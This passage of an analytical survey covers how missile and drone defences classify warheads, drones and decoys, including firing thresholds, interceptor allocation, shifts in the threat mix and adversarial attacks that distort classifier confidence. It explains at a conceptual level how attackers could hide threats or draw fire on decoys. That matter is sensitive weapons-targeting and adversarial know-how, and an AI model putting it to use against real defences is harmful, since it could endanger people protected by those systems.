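A precise sensor may have time to examine only a few objects. Weiner and Rocklin suggest first using a cruder sensor to examine every object and select the ones for the precise sensor. They call this bulk filtering.

In the same example of one warhead and ten decoys, a precise sensor (k of 3) that can measure only three objects has a 27 per cent chance of measuring the warhead if it picks them at random. If a crude sensor (k of 1) first ranks all eleven objects and the precise sensor measures the top three, the chance rises to about 62 per cent, even though the crude sensor would be nearly useless for deciding what to shoot at.

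The best arrangement puts two thresholds on the crude sensor. Objects above the upper threshold go straight onto the target list, objects below the lower one are discarded, and the precise sensor measures the rest. The defence sets the gap between the thresholds so that the precise sensor receives exactly as many objects as it can handle. In Weiner and Rocklin's example, using both sensors works far better than using either alone when interceptors are few. The advantage shrinks as the number of interceptors grows, because a defence with interceptors to spare shoots mostly at decoys anyway.

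If the first defensive layer passes its measurements to the second, the second can work with a worse sensor. Passing on only the data about objects the first layer classified as warheads works almost as well as passing on everything, and needs much less communication. Sharing data helps most when the second layer's sensor is poor.

### Picking the most warhead-like object

In *Parametric Classification Techniques for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, Silberman (1998) points out that applying a threshold to each object separately is the wrong approach for many missiles. Silberman studied shorter-range missiles that each carry one warhead, and interceptors that can hit only one object. If one object is the warhead, none of the others can be. A threshold might still label three objects as warheads, or none, when the interceptor needs exactly one target. The system should therefore compare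 the objects and pick the one most likely to be the warhead.

A system makes better use of the same sensor when it compares objects than when it tests each one against a threshold. In Silberman's example, a threshold that balances the two kinds of error misclassifies 33 per cent of warheads and 33 per cent of harmless objects. When the system has to choose between one warhead and one harmless object, it picks the wrong one only 15 per cent of the time.

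The gain also holds for one warhead and ten decoys with k = 3. A threshold set to average one shot misses the warhead about 18 per cent of the time, and it sometimes fires at two or three objects and sometimes at none. Ranking all eleven objects and firing one interceptor at the top one misses about 10 per cent of the time. But with 100 decoys of the same quality, the top object is the wrong one about 32 per cent of the time.

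Silberman shows that choosing the most warhead-like object by likelihood ratio works better than choosing the one whose readings are closest to those of a typical warhead, because the ratio also accounts for how common such readings are among decoys. In his example, with many harmless objects present, choosing by likelihood ratio gave the wrong object one time in two, compared with five times in six for choosing by closeness to a typical warhead.

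Silberman's example uses six simulated warheads and ten simulated harmless objects. The error levels off at one half only because three of the six warheads happened to look more warhead-like than all ten harmless objects. He accepts that a larger sample might contain a worse case. He also warns that k describes a sensor exactly only if the readings of both classes form bell curves of equal width, which he says is rare. More generally, an error rate calculated from simulated objects is only as accurate as the simulation, and the calculation cannot correct for decoys that the engineers did not imagine.

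Ranking requires the defence to see all the objects before it fires. In Weiner and Rocklin's example of two warheads and four decoys against two interceptors, the defence always does better if it can see the whole attack first. It also doesn't need to know how many of the objects are decoys, since it can fire at the most threatening ones until the interceptors run out. This may be possible against a missile that releases everything in space at once, but not against drones that arrive over several hours. Nobody knows in advance how many of those drones are armed, so a crew facing them again needs a threshold that changes with the number of interceptors it has left.

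### Fire, look, fire again

Interceptors sometimes miss, so a defence has to decide how many to send at each object. *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (Hong, 2026) proves that a defence with time for only one salvo does best against identical threats by spreading its interceptors evenly. Against ten threats, 21 interceptors that each hit 80 per cent of the time let through 3.7 per cent of the threats on average if spread evenly. If assigned at random, they let through 17.4 per cent, because some threats get several interceptors and others none.

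Hong's model has no decoys, but they are easy to add. If the ten threats fly among 40 decoys that the defence can't tell apart from them, 21 interceptors can cover only 21 of the 50 objects, and about 66 per cent of the threats get through even with the best allocation rule.

Atkinson and Kress (2025), in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, model a defender who faces threats one after another and has time to check the result of each salvo before firing again. If each interceptor hits 70 per cent of the time and the defender will fire up to three at each threat, each threat has a 2.7 per cent chance of getting through, however the defender times the shots. The average number of interceptors used, however, depends on the timing.

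| Firing plan | Interceptors used per threat on average |
|---|---|
| Three at once | 3 |
| One, look, then two | 1.6 |
| One, look, one, look, one | 1.39 |

Most of the saving comes from the first look. Atkinson and Kress conclude that a defender should pay for the radar and command systems that allow it, but that further looks may not be worth the money. They also prove that later salvos should never be smaller than earlier ones, because there is a good chance the defender will not need the later ones.

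If the threats are sure to outlast the stock, the best plan is to fire interceptors one at a time. A defender with 100 interceptors would then destroy 70 threats on average, against about 45 if it fired them in pairs. Each interceptor kept in stock would later destroy 0.7 of a threat on average, the same as one fired now at a certain threat. Firing at anything doubtful therefore reduces the expected number of threats destroyed, so the threshold against decoys rises towards 1.

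Checking the result of each shot before firing again also reduces the number of interceptors used on decoys. A decoy that the defender mistakes for a threat, and that is as easy to hit, uses up 1.39 interceptors on average if the defender fires up to three one at a time, and three if the defender fires them all at once. The defender saves interceptors only if it can see that the decoy has been hit. Atkinson and Kress assume that the defender always knows whether an interceptor has destroyed its target.

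The newest work, *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), keeps that assumption and limits how many interceptors the defence can fire in each round. It finds that spreading fire evenly over the surviving threats is the best policy if all threats are equally hard to hit, and remains sensible if the defender doesn't know which are harder. However, the defender must use its full capacity in every round, so the model cannot be used to decide when to hold fire against possible decoys.

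### Warheads and decoys in space today

The United States relies on a single system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, to protect its mainland from intercontinental missiles. Its 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California, are designed to hit warheads while they coast through space. There is no air there to slow light decoys, so they follow the same path as the warhead for 20 to 30 minutes.

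The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), the fullest recent public assessment, examines attacks by one or ten North Korean missiles. Its study group expects that a carefully engineered new interceptor would fix some of the system's reliability problems, but that the problem of telling warheads from decoys "will remain unsolved". The group does not expect the system to defend reliably against more than the simplest attacks within 15 years.

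By their account, the defence would send four or five interceptors at each object it could not rule out, because interceptors are unreliable. At that rate, 44 interceptors would cover only eight to eleven objects. Even ten missiles without decoys would take 40 to 50 interceptors.

Firing one interceptor at a time and checking the result before firing another would conserve interceptors, but nobody has tested the system in that mode. The sensors may also be unable to confirm a kill. Infrared detectors on commercial satellites monitor for the flash of a collision and might distinguish a shattered warhead from a burst balloon, but the study group doubts that they could distinguish a warhead from a piece of the booster. If the defence has picked the wrong object, all five interceptors will be aimed at it.

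The tests provide little evidence of how well interceptors can tell targets from decoys. Interceptors destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, which shows that they can sometimes hit an object they have already identified. As of 2021, no test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures. When tests did include decoys, engineers made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference, so k was very large in those tests.

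Other official judgements are more favourable. The Pentagon's testing office concluded in 2024 that the system, with all its planned sensors, had demonstrated that it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, disputed the first edition of the physicists' study, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

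The testing office and the physicists disagree less than they seem to, since the study group also accepts that the system may have some capability against one or a few missiles with simple countermeasures. They differ over whether a real attacker would use so few missiles and such simple countermeasures. US intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that new missile powers would probably have countermeasures by the time they flight-tested intercontinental missiles. In June 2024 North Korea tested what it claimed was a missile with three warheads and a decoy. The test probably failed, so it is good evidence that North Korea is trying to build a decoy but only weak evidence that it has a working one. A 2026 talk to the society, *The "Golden Dome"*, repeated that the system has not yet been shown to defend reliably against a realistic threat.

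The Pentagon plans to add 21 new interceptors around the end of the decade, at more than half a billion dollars each. Each will carry several kill vehicles, which home in on targets and hit them. The study group notes that this lets the defence attack more objects but doesn't help it pick out the warhead. In Weiner and Rocklin's terms, the Pentagon is buying a larger stock to make up for a low k.

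## When the attacker changes the mix or the decoys

The thresholds above are right only if the classifier's probabilities are right. An attacker can make those probabilities wrong by sending a different mix of threats and decoys, or by sending better decoys. Engineers can often correct for a different mix without changing the classifier, but better decoys weaken the evidence the classifier relies on. A defender who mistakes one change for the other may move the threshold in the wrong direction.

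### When only the mix changes

Label shift is a change in base rates while each class still looks the same to the sensor. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of threats and decoys, and it gives an object a 0.9 probability of being a threat. The odds are 9 to 1, and because the training mix was even, the likelihood ratio is also 9. Now the attacker sends 19 decoys for each threat, a base rate of 5 per cent. The odds are 1 to 19 before the reading and 9 to 19 after it, so the probability of a threat is about 0.32. A crew that fires above 0.5 would fire on the uncorrected score but not on the corrected one.

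The correction needs no retraining, since only the base rate has changed. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) describes a system that takes the likelihood ratio from a trained network and moves only the threshold as the mix changes. One test used mammography data in which the rare class became four times rarer than in training. Each method received a score from 0 to 1 based on the share of real cases it found and the share of its alarms that were correct. The score fell from 0.45 to 0.28 for an ordinary network and from 0.72 to 0.68 for the adjusting system.

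### Estimating the new mix without labels

The defence needs the new base rate, but during an attack nobody can say which objects were real. It can still estimate the rate by counting how many objects exceed a threshold. If readings are measured in standard deviations, with the average decoy at 0 and the average threat at 3, then k is 3. A threshold of 1.5, halfway between them, flags 93.3 per cent of threats and 6.7 per cent of decoys. If it flags 11 per cent of all arriving objects, the share of threats must be about (11 − 6.7) / (93.3 − 6.7), or 5 per cent.

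Statisticians call this black-box shift estimation. According to *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025), the most common method is probably maximum likelihood estimation, which selects the base rate that makes the observed scores most probable. One way to find that rate is to correct every score using a guessed base rate, take the average of the corrected scores as the next guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing.

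The estimate is rough when few objects have arrived or when the sensor is poor. With 100 objects and a k of 3, the counting method estimates a true share of 5 per cent with a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. With a k of 1, the standard error is about 12 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless. Small errors also matter more when threats are rare. A defender who estimates a base rate of 2 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent will set the likelihood-ratio threshold at about half what it should be.

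Alsulaimawi's system updates its estimate with each new object. When the rare class jumped from 3 to 12 per cent, the estimate took 30 to 50 objects to catch up. A hospital can tolerate a lag of 50 patients, but an attack by ten missiles would be over before the estimate caught up. A night with hundreds of drones would leave more time for it to adjust. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, developed one method that processes images in batches and another that updates as each image arrives. Compared with the best earlier methods, the batch method cut the error in the estimated mix by up to 40 per cent, and the running method cut it by up to 12 per cent.

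Estimation errors can also compound. Alsulaimawi's system treats its most confident classifications as correct and uses them to update the base rate. If the network is badly calibrated, wrong classifications shift the threshold, which causes more wrong classifications. In his tests, the system did worse than black-box estimation once the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities passed about 0.20. He recommends turning on the updating only when the gap is below 0.05.

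### A threshold for the worst mix

A defender who cannot estimate the mix in time can use the minimax threshold, where the miss rate times the loss from a miss equals the false-alarm rate times the loss from a false alarm. The expected loss per object is then the same whether 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the objects are threats, and no other threshold has a smaller worst-case expected loss.

With a k of 3, and missed threats and shots at decoys weighted equally, the minimax threshold is the halfway point, 1.5, and the system misjudges 6.7 per cent of objects at every base rate. A threshold tuned to a 5 per cent base rate is higher, at about 2.5, and misjudges only 2.1 per cent of objects as long as the forecast holds. It rarely fires at decoys but misses 30 per cent of threats, which adds few errors when threats are scarce. If the attacker moves to 50 per cent threats, the tuned threshold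 misjudges 15.4 per cent of objects, against 6.7 per cent for minimax.

The attacker has a strong reason to make that move, because three in ten armed drones get through against the tuned threshold, compared with one in fifteen against the minimax threshold. The expected base rate is a forecast of an opponent's decision, as it was in Weiner and Rocklin's model, where the attacker chose its payload. Choi and Seo (2025), in *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, restate the classical result that the minimax rule is the best rule for the least favourable base rate, which is 50 per cent in this example.

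The same principle applies when a miss and a wasted shot are not equally bad, but the threshold changes. If a miss is ten times as bad as a wasted shot, an interceptor using the minimax threshold misses 1.8 per cent of threats and fires at 18 per cent of decoys.

Minimax is a poor rule for telling friends from enemies, though, because it ignores the defender's rough knowledge of how many friendly aircraft are flying. If engaging a friend is nine times as bad as missing an enemy, the minimax threshold from the same curves would have the system engage about 1.9 per cent of friends, however many there are. In the 2003 Iraq war, friendly flights outnumbered enemy targets by about 4,000 to one. At that ratio, the system would engage about 78 friends for each enemy that appeared.

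### When the decoys improve

Now suppose the mix stays at 5 per cent threats and the decoys get better. Their average reading rises from 0 to 2, so k falls from 3 to 1. The minimax threshold is still at 1.5 and still misses 6.7 per cent of threats, but it now fires at 69 per cent of decoys, up from 6.7 per cent.

A base-rate correction makes things worse. The system now flags about 70 per cent of all objects. If the counting method is still based on how decoys used to look, it gives an estimate that nearly three-quarters of the objects are threats. The correction then lowers the threshold to match, and the system fires at 80 per cent of decoys.

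Moving the threshold by hand helps only a little. With a k of 1, the single threshold with the lowest worst-case error rate across all base rates misclassifies 31 per cent of threats and 31 per cent of decoys. To do better, the defence needs a sensor that detects some other difference between threats and decoys, or enough examples of the new decoys to retrain the classifier, if there is still a difference for it to learn.

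More threats and better decoys can look the same from the ground. Suppose the share of readings above 1.5 rises from 11 to 37 per cent. Threats may have risen from 5 to 35 per cent of objects, or they may still be 5 per cent while better decoys have cut k to 1.9. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, more threats would call for lowering the threshold from 2.5 to 1.7, and better decoys for raising it to 3.6. If threats had increased, a defender who raised the threshold to 3.6 would miss 72 per cent of them.

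In this example, the full spread of readings might eventually settle the matter, since two narrow humps look different from one broad one, but this doesn't work in general. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that if any kind of change is possible, two situations can produce identical unlabelled data and still need different thresholds. Only labelled examples from the new conditions can separate them, and halving the error in the threshold takes about four times as many examples. In air defence, labelling an example usually requires finding the wreckage and looking inside.

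Real changes often combine the two. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied retinal-scan classifiers that made many wrong predictions and kept making them when the image changed slightly. Correcting for a different mix of diseases in the test set closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the models' stability and their accuracy, and the rest had other causes. Alsulaimawi's system lost less than 5 per cent of its score when he added a little noise to the readings within each class, but with a lot of noise the score on the mammography data fell from 0.82 to below 0.35.

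Some methods allow for classes that have changed. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* proposes base-rate estimates that tolerate some contaminated data, but it leaves to future work contamination by a deliberate opponent, the case that matters most here. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) sets out a more general approach. The defender specifies a range of ways each class might look, finds the pair, one from each class, that is hardest to tell apart, and sets a likelihood-ratio threshold for that pair.

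To get this protection against decoys with any k between 3 and 1, the defender has to plan for the hardest case, a k of 1, and move the threshold to 2.5. The system then never misclassifies more than 31 per cent of either class, but it misses 31 per cent of threats even if the attacker keeps sending the old, poor decoys.

### Choosing the threshold at random

An attacker who learns a fixed threshold can design attacks that stay just below it. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) work out how a defender should respond. They wrote about spam, fraudulent accounts and other online abuse.

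Dritsoula and colleagues study a game in which each visitor to a system is an attacker with some known probability, and otherwise an ordinary user whose behaviour follows a known pattern. The attacker chooses how aggressively to act. A more aggressive attack earns a larger reward, which the attacker keeps even if caught, but an attacker who is caught loses a fixed amount. The defender gains that amount with each catch and loses some for each ordinary user wrongly flagged. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing alone.

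A single threshold usually can't be part of an equilibrium. If the defender flags everyone who uses a server 50 times or more, the attacker will use it 49 times. The defender then does better with a threshold of 49, so the attacker drops to 48, and so on. Eventually the defender is flagging so many ordinary users that it would do better to raise the threshold again.

In equilibrium the defender picks the threshold at random. Each threshold's probability equals the attacker's extra reward from going one step further, divided by the penalty for getting caught. In one of their examples, a fifth of visitors are attackers, and ordinary users access a server about 20 times out of a possible 100. Each access earns the attacker 1 unit, the penalty for getting caught is 120, and the defender's penalty for a false alarm is 140. Their formulas give each threshold from 24 to 100 a probability of 1 in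 120, and the defender flags nobody the rest of the time, about 36 per cent.

Under this rule, one more access earns the attacker 1 unit but adds a 1 in 120 chance of losing 120 units, so its expected gain is zero. The attacker makes 23 units on average whether it accesses the server 23 times or 100, and knowing the rule doesn't help it. Its best strategy is to copy the pattern of ordinary users within that range.

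A higher false-alarm penalty moves the defender towards higher thresholds. If the penalty doubles, the lowest threshold in use rises from 24 to 26 and the attacker's average gain rises to 25 units. If it grows tenfold, the lowest threshold rises to 29 and the gain to 28 units. The defender moves probability from low thresholds to flagging nobody.

A defender who follows the equilibrium strategy is also guaranteed an expected result no worse than the equilibrium result, however the attacker behaves.

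The probabilities don't carry over to air defence. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that spam filtering breaks their assumptions, because a spammer gains nothing from a blocked email. An attacker likewise gains little from a drone that is shot down short of its target. Decoys break the assumptions in the opposite way, because they succeed by getting shot at. The case for being unpredictable is stronger than the case for using the formula, because an attacker who sends drones night after night can see which ones get through and could learn a fixed threshold.

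But randomising the threshold causes more errors when the other side is not adapting. Suppose that, with a k of 3, the system uses a threshold of 1 half the time and 2 the other half. It then misclassifies 9.1 per cent of threats and the same share of harmless objects, against 6.7 per cent of each with a fixed threshold of 1.5. Friendly pilots are not trying to outguess the system, so they would bear the extra risk without benefiting. An inquiry into a downed airliner might also have to report that the aircraft would have been safe on most other draws, which is hard to defend.

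Random thresholds are therefore unacceptable for deciding whether an aircraft is friendly. They are easier to justify for deciding whether an enemy object is worth an interceptor, where a bad draw wastes a shot or lets through a weapon that a fixed threshold might have stopped. A defender who wants some unpredictability in both decisions could set a minimum firing threshold and randomise only above it. Friendly aircraft would face no more danger than if the threshold were fixed at that minimum, but more enemies would get through.

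A defender can also be unpredictable by keeping its sensors secret. In simulations by Dritsoula and colleagues, a defender who adds a second source of evidence gains most while the attacker doesn't know about it. Once both sides know and have adjusted, the defender loses most of that gain but still does better than with one source.

### Training the classifier for a changed mix

Engineers can also train the classifier to handle changes in the class mix. In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) train a classifier against a simulated opponent that repeatedly changes the mix, within a set distance of the original, to raise the classifier's error as much as possible. This trains the classifier to do well even on the worst mix in that range.

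They tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A standard network misclassified about 24 per cent of the images overall but about 80 per cent in some classes, so an opponent could raise the error sharply by sending more images from the hard classes. Robust training lowered the error on such hostile mixes by about 2.5 percentage points on new images and by about 8 on the training images. Training worked best when the opponent had little freedom to change the mix, and became unstable when it had more. Training from the start on one fixed hostile mix worked worse, because the network had to learn the hardest patterns first and ended up poor on the easy classes.

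Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, get similar protection without retraining. They prove that, in theory, the best robust classifier is the ordinary one with each class's score multiplied by a fixed weight. They choose the weights with a small labelled set so that the classifier does as well as possible on the worst mix within a chosen distance of the expected one. With only two classes, such as threats and decoys, reweighting the scores is the same as moving the threshold, so robust training can beat a well-placed threshold only if the original classifier learned poor likelihood ratios, for instance because it saw too few examples of one class.

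Choi and Seo used minimax training to address that problem. In their hardest ten-class test, half the classes had only one training image for every hundred in the others. Their method reached 51.5 per cent accuracy on the worst class, compared with 41.7 for a strong existing method that aims at an even mix, but its average accuracy was lower, at 65.9 per cent compared with 72.2. In a milder test, where the smallest class had a tenth as many images as the largest, an older method beat theirs on both worst-class and average accuracy. *Robust Generalization with Adaptive Optimal Transport Priors for Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) reports gains in both average and worst-case accuracy on artificial data with a changed mix, but its method uses three to eight labelled examples of each class from the new conditions, which a defender might have after a first raid.

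### What the worst case costs on ordinary days

A commander may object that worst-case thresholds guard against rare attacks but waste shots every day. The objection is right when, for example, 5 per cent of 1,000 objects are threats. The minimax threshold then wastes about 64 shots on decoys, and the tuned threshold about six. The minimax threshold also stops 12 more threats, but if a wasted shot and a missed threat count equally, that is far too few to justify the extra wasted shots.

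Zhang and colleagues agree that preparing for the very worst mix may be "overly pessimistic". *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) shows that robust training has the better guarantee if the real change is the worst one the designers allowed for. Real changes are often less severe, and then the objection holds because the extra caution was unnecessary. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a compromise in which the designer ignores a chosen fraction of the worst cases, so that the system doesn't overcompensate for rare events.

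The simplest way to handle a changed mix is to prepare for a plausible range. The attacker's choice of mix is limited because armed drones cost more than empty ones and factories can produce only so many. If staff expect 5 to 20 per cent of objects to be threats, the threshold tuned to 20 per cent has the smallest worst-case error over that range. The table shows the share of objects on which each threshold errs, with a k of 3 and equal costs.

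| Threshold | 5% threats | 20% threats | 50% threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to 5% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 15.4% |
| Set for a range of 5–20% | 3.1% | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| Minimax | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Always tuned to the true mix | 2.1% | 5.0% | 6.7% |

The range threshold makes one more error per 100 objects on an ordinary day but nearly halves the damage if the forecast is badly wrong, so most defenders should probably use it. Full minimax makes sense where an attack could bring any mix of objects and nobody will have time to count them, provided defenders have enough interceptors to fire 64 at decoys for every 1,000 objects.

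The objection is much stronger against thresholds set in anticipation of better decoys, which would let nearly a third of threats through every night to limit the harm from decoys that may not exist. Until there is evidence of new decoys, a defender does better to keep the threshold that suits the known ones and watch the share of objects that the system flags. If that share suddenly jumps, people should examine some of the objects that came down before the software corrects the base rate.

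## Laboratory tests of classifier probabilities under manipulation

The thresholds above turn a probability into a decision, usually on the assumption that the probability is reliable. Computer scientists have tested how classifier probabilities change when someone deliberately alters the input. They mostly use photographs, which are plentiful and whose correct labels are known.

### Expected calibration error

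An image classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the label it picks. To check calibration, researchers sort test images into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of labels that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of images in each bin.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 objects. For 60 of them its average confidence is 0.95, but only 51 labels (85 per cent) are right, a gap of 0.10. For the other 40 its average confidence is 0.70 and 30 labels (75 per cent) are right, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The classifier is overconfident about the first group and underconfident about the second, but the ECE includes only the size of each gap, not its direction.

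### Changing the confidence but not the label

In *Calibration Attacks* (2024), Obadinma, Zhu and Guo tested two common types of neural network on three sets of images, including German traffic signs. They altered each image slightly without changing the classifier's label. Some alterations lowered the classifier's confidence and others raised it. The most harmful combination lowered confidence in correct labels and raised it in wrong ones. The table shows one network's results on a set of everyday images with 100 classes. The network's accuracy is 88.1 per cent in every row.

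| Images | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Confidence raised | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Confidence lowered | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Lowered if right, raised if wrong | 0.50 | 0.61 |

On the traffic signs, the worst combination raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.02 to 0.42, while the network still classified 97 per cent of the signs correctly.

An engagement threshold can fail completely under an attack that changes a classifier's probabilities but not its labels. Suppose a system fires when the probability of a threat is above 0.9, and the classifier gives an incoming drone 0.95. If an alteration lowers that to 0.6, the system no longer fires, but an accuracy test records no error because the label is still "threat" at any probability above 0.5. An attacker could hide every threat this way. Drawing fire with a correctly labelled decoy would be harder,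 because its threat probability would have to rise past 0.5, which would change its label.

When interceptors are plentiful and the engagement threshold falls to, say, 0.2, the risk shifts from missing threats to firing at decoys. An attacker can then raise a correctly labelled decoy's threat probability from 0.05 to 0.4 and draw a shot without changing its label, while a threat that keeps its label stays above the threshold. A real enemy has no reason to keep the labels unchanged, so it could do more harm than these experiments show.

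Emde, Pinto and colleagues got a similar result on ImageNet in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024). The expected calibration error (ECE) of a standard network rose from 3.7 to 47.2 per cent with every label unchanged. They also point out that an attacker might want operators to notice the damage, because operators who monitor calibration may withdraw the system.

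The alterations are hard to detect. Obadinma and colleagues tried three standard detectors of manipulated images. On the everyday images, one detector perfectly separated clean images from those altered by ordinary, label-changing attacks. It scored 70 per cent on attacks that only lowered confidence and 52 per cent on attacks that only raised it, where 50 per cent is guessing. Keeping the network secret helps a defender somewhat more, since images altered to lower one network's confidence raised the ECE of a different network only from 0.05 to between 0.10 and 0.20.

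More recent studies have found the weakness in other kinds of classifier. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, attacked classifiers that work on networks of linked items, such as bank accounts joined by payments. Across nine recalibration methods, the ECE after the attack ranged from 0.03 to 0.12 on one standard dataset. They also proved that an attack that lowers confidence as far as possible produces an ECE equal to the accuracy minus 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The possible ECE therefore rises with accuracy, and could reach 0.45 for a classifier with two classes and 95 per cent accuracy.

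They claim the same for attacks that raise confidence, but that doesn't follow from the usual definition of ECE. A classifier that is always 100 per cent confident has an ECE of one minus its accuracy, which falls as accuracy rises. The measurements by Obadinma and colleagues fit the usual definition.

Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, report a "calibration collapse" in detectors of AI-made images. When they altered only a strip at the top or bottom of each image, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.17 to 0.25. "Collapse" is a strong word for that rise, especially as the ECE was already poor on clean images, which the detector classified with 97 per cent accuracy. The alterations also changed many of the detector's labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect on confidence. The paper gives two very different figures, 78 per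 cent and 36 per cent, for the share of fake images that passed as real under attack. The result on clean images is probably more useful for air defence, because it shows that a detector can rank objects almost perfectly and still give them the wrong probabilities.

Language models have a similar problem. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the expected calibration error of the confidence they state in words rose in most cases after an attack.

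### How far images resemble radar tracks

In these experiments the researchers changed the numbers that reach the classifier. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for such networks, contains about 150,000 numbers, and an attacker can change each one separately. A radar track contains far fewer, and the laws of motion limit how they can vary together. An enemy without access to the data inside the radar also has to change the object or the signal, and the effect has to survive changes in distance and viewing angle as well as the radar's own processing. Radar researchers have tested some of this directly.

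The experiments alter images only slightly, so they are closest to antisimulation, where the attacker disguises the weapon itself. They resemble decoys less, because a decoy is a different object from the weapon.

The published ECE figures also leave out the consequences of errors, because Obadinma and colleagues measured only calibration, not the decisions that depend on it. Suppose an attack lowers a classifier's confidence from 0.95 to 0.75 on a group of threats that it labels correctly 95 per cent of the time. The ECE for that group rises from 0 to 0.20. A system with a threshold of 0.9 would then miss every threat in the group, while one with a threshold of 0.7 would still engage all those labelled correctly. The ECE figures show that scores can become badly miscalibrated, but they can't be converted into a number of missed threats or mistaken engagements.

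### Recalibrating and retraining

The simplest remedy is to recalibrate the classifier on fresh labelled data. In temperature scaling, the most common method, engineers divide the classifier's raw outputs by a single number, chosen so that the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. Adversarial training, in which engineers train the classifier on manipulated images with the correct labels, takes more computation. Obadinma and colleagues tested these and other defences against their most harmful attack on the same everyday images.

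| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Temperature scaling | 88% | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Adversarial training, label attacks | 79% | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Adversarial training, confidence attacks | 84% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Raising low confidences | 88% | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| A leading attack-resistant network | 62% | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Temperature scaling improved the classifier's probabilities on clean images but not under attack. The attack gives wrong answers higher confidence than right ones, and temperature scaling can't correct that order because it rescales all the scores together. New data would help more if they included labelled examples of the attack, but a defender seldom has these before the first raid.

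Raising low confidences worked best among the defences that kept accuracy at 88 per cent. This defence assumes that an accurate classifier is seldom unsure for good reason, so a low score probably means that somebody has tampered with the image. That assumption is dangerous when telling friends from enemies, because the defence would raise a justified confidence of 0.6 to near certainty. The attack-resistant network in the last row barely changed under attack, but it was already badly calibrated and misclassified more than a third of the images.

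Adversarial training did better in other tests. On the traffic signs it held the ECE to 0.16 after the attack. Emde and colleagues found that on ImageNet the ECE of an adversarially trained network rose only from 9.0 to 13.5 per cent under attack, though an ordinary network had an ECE of 3.7 per cent before the attack. The protection depends on which attacks the training covered. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) found that an adversarially trained model did badly when the attack targeted its uncertainty instead of its label. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) trained a model that matches images with text to protect both. Under a strong standard set of attacks, it had higher accuracy and a lower ECE than earlier methods.

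### Bounds on the worst case

An engineer can also try to prove how bad the calibration could get. Emde and colleagues average a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an image, a technique which guarantees that alterations up to a given size will not change the label or move the confidence outside a known range. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, is worst when every right answer has the lowest confidence in its range and every wrong answer has the highest, and this gives an exact bound on the score.

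The ECE is harder to bound because an alteration can move an image into a different confidence bin. Emde and colleagues search numerically for the arrangement that gives the highest ECE. They call the result approximate because the true maximum could be higher than the one the search finds.

On a set of small images with ten classes, the worst-case expected calibration error found was about 11 per cent for the smallest alterations and 56 per cent for alterations 20 times as large. Training the network against attacks on its calibration reduced these figures to 10 and 47 per cent. The same training made almost no difference on ImageNet.

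*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error in each confidence bin for 11 sets of medical images. The bound is the sum of the error measured on clean data, an allowance for the limited sample and an estimate of how far altering an image could move the confidence. On familiar data it held in 90 to 99 per cent of bins in most tests, compared with a third to a half for simpler methods that use the error measured on altered examples as the bound.

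The bound was very loose, however, typically differing from the measured error by 0.3 to 0.6 on a scale with a maximum of 1. It also relies on the calibration data resembling the new data. When the two differed, the bound held in only 23 to 57 per cent of bins for one type of network. Fillioux and colleagues describe the work as an exploratory first step.

Both methods cover only alterations up to a chosen size. The designer of a decoy doesn't have to respect that limit.

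### Giving a set of labels, or none

Conformal prediction lets a classifier output several labels when it is uncertain. Designers run the classifier on labelled examples and record the probability it gives the true class each time. If, for example, that probability is at least 0.3 in 90 per cent of the examples, the system then outputs every class with a probability of 0.3 or more. An object with a 0.9 probability of being a threat is labelled "threat", and one with 0.6 for threat and 0.4 for decoy is labelled "threat or decoy".

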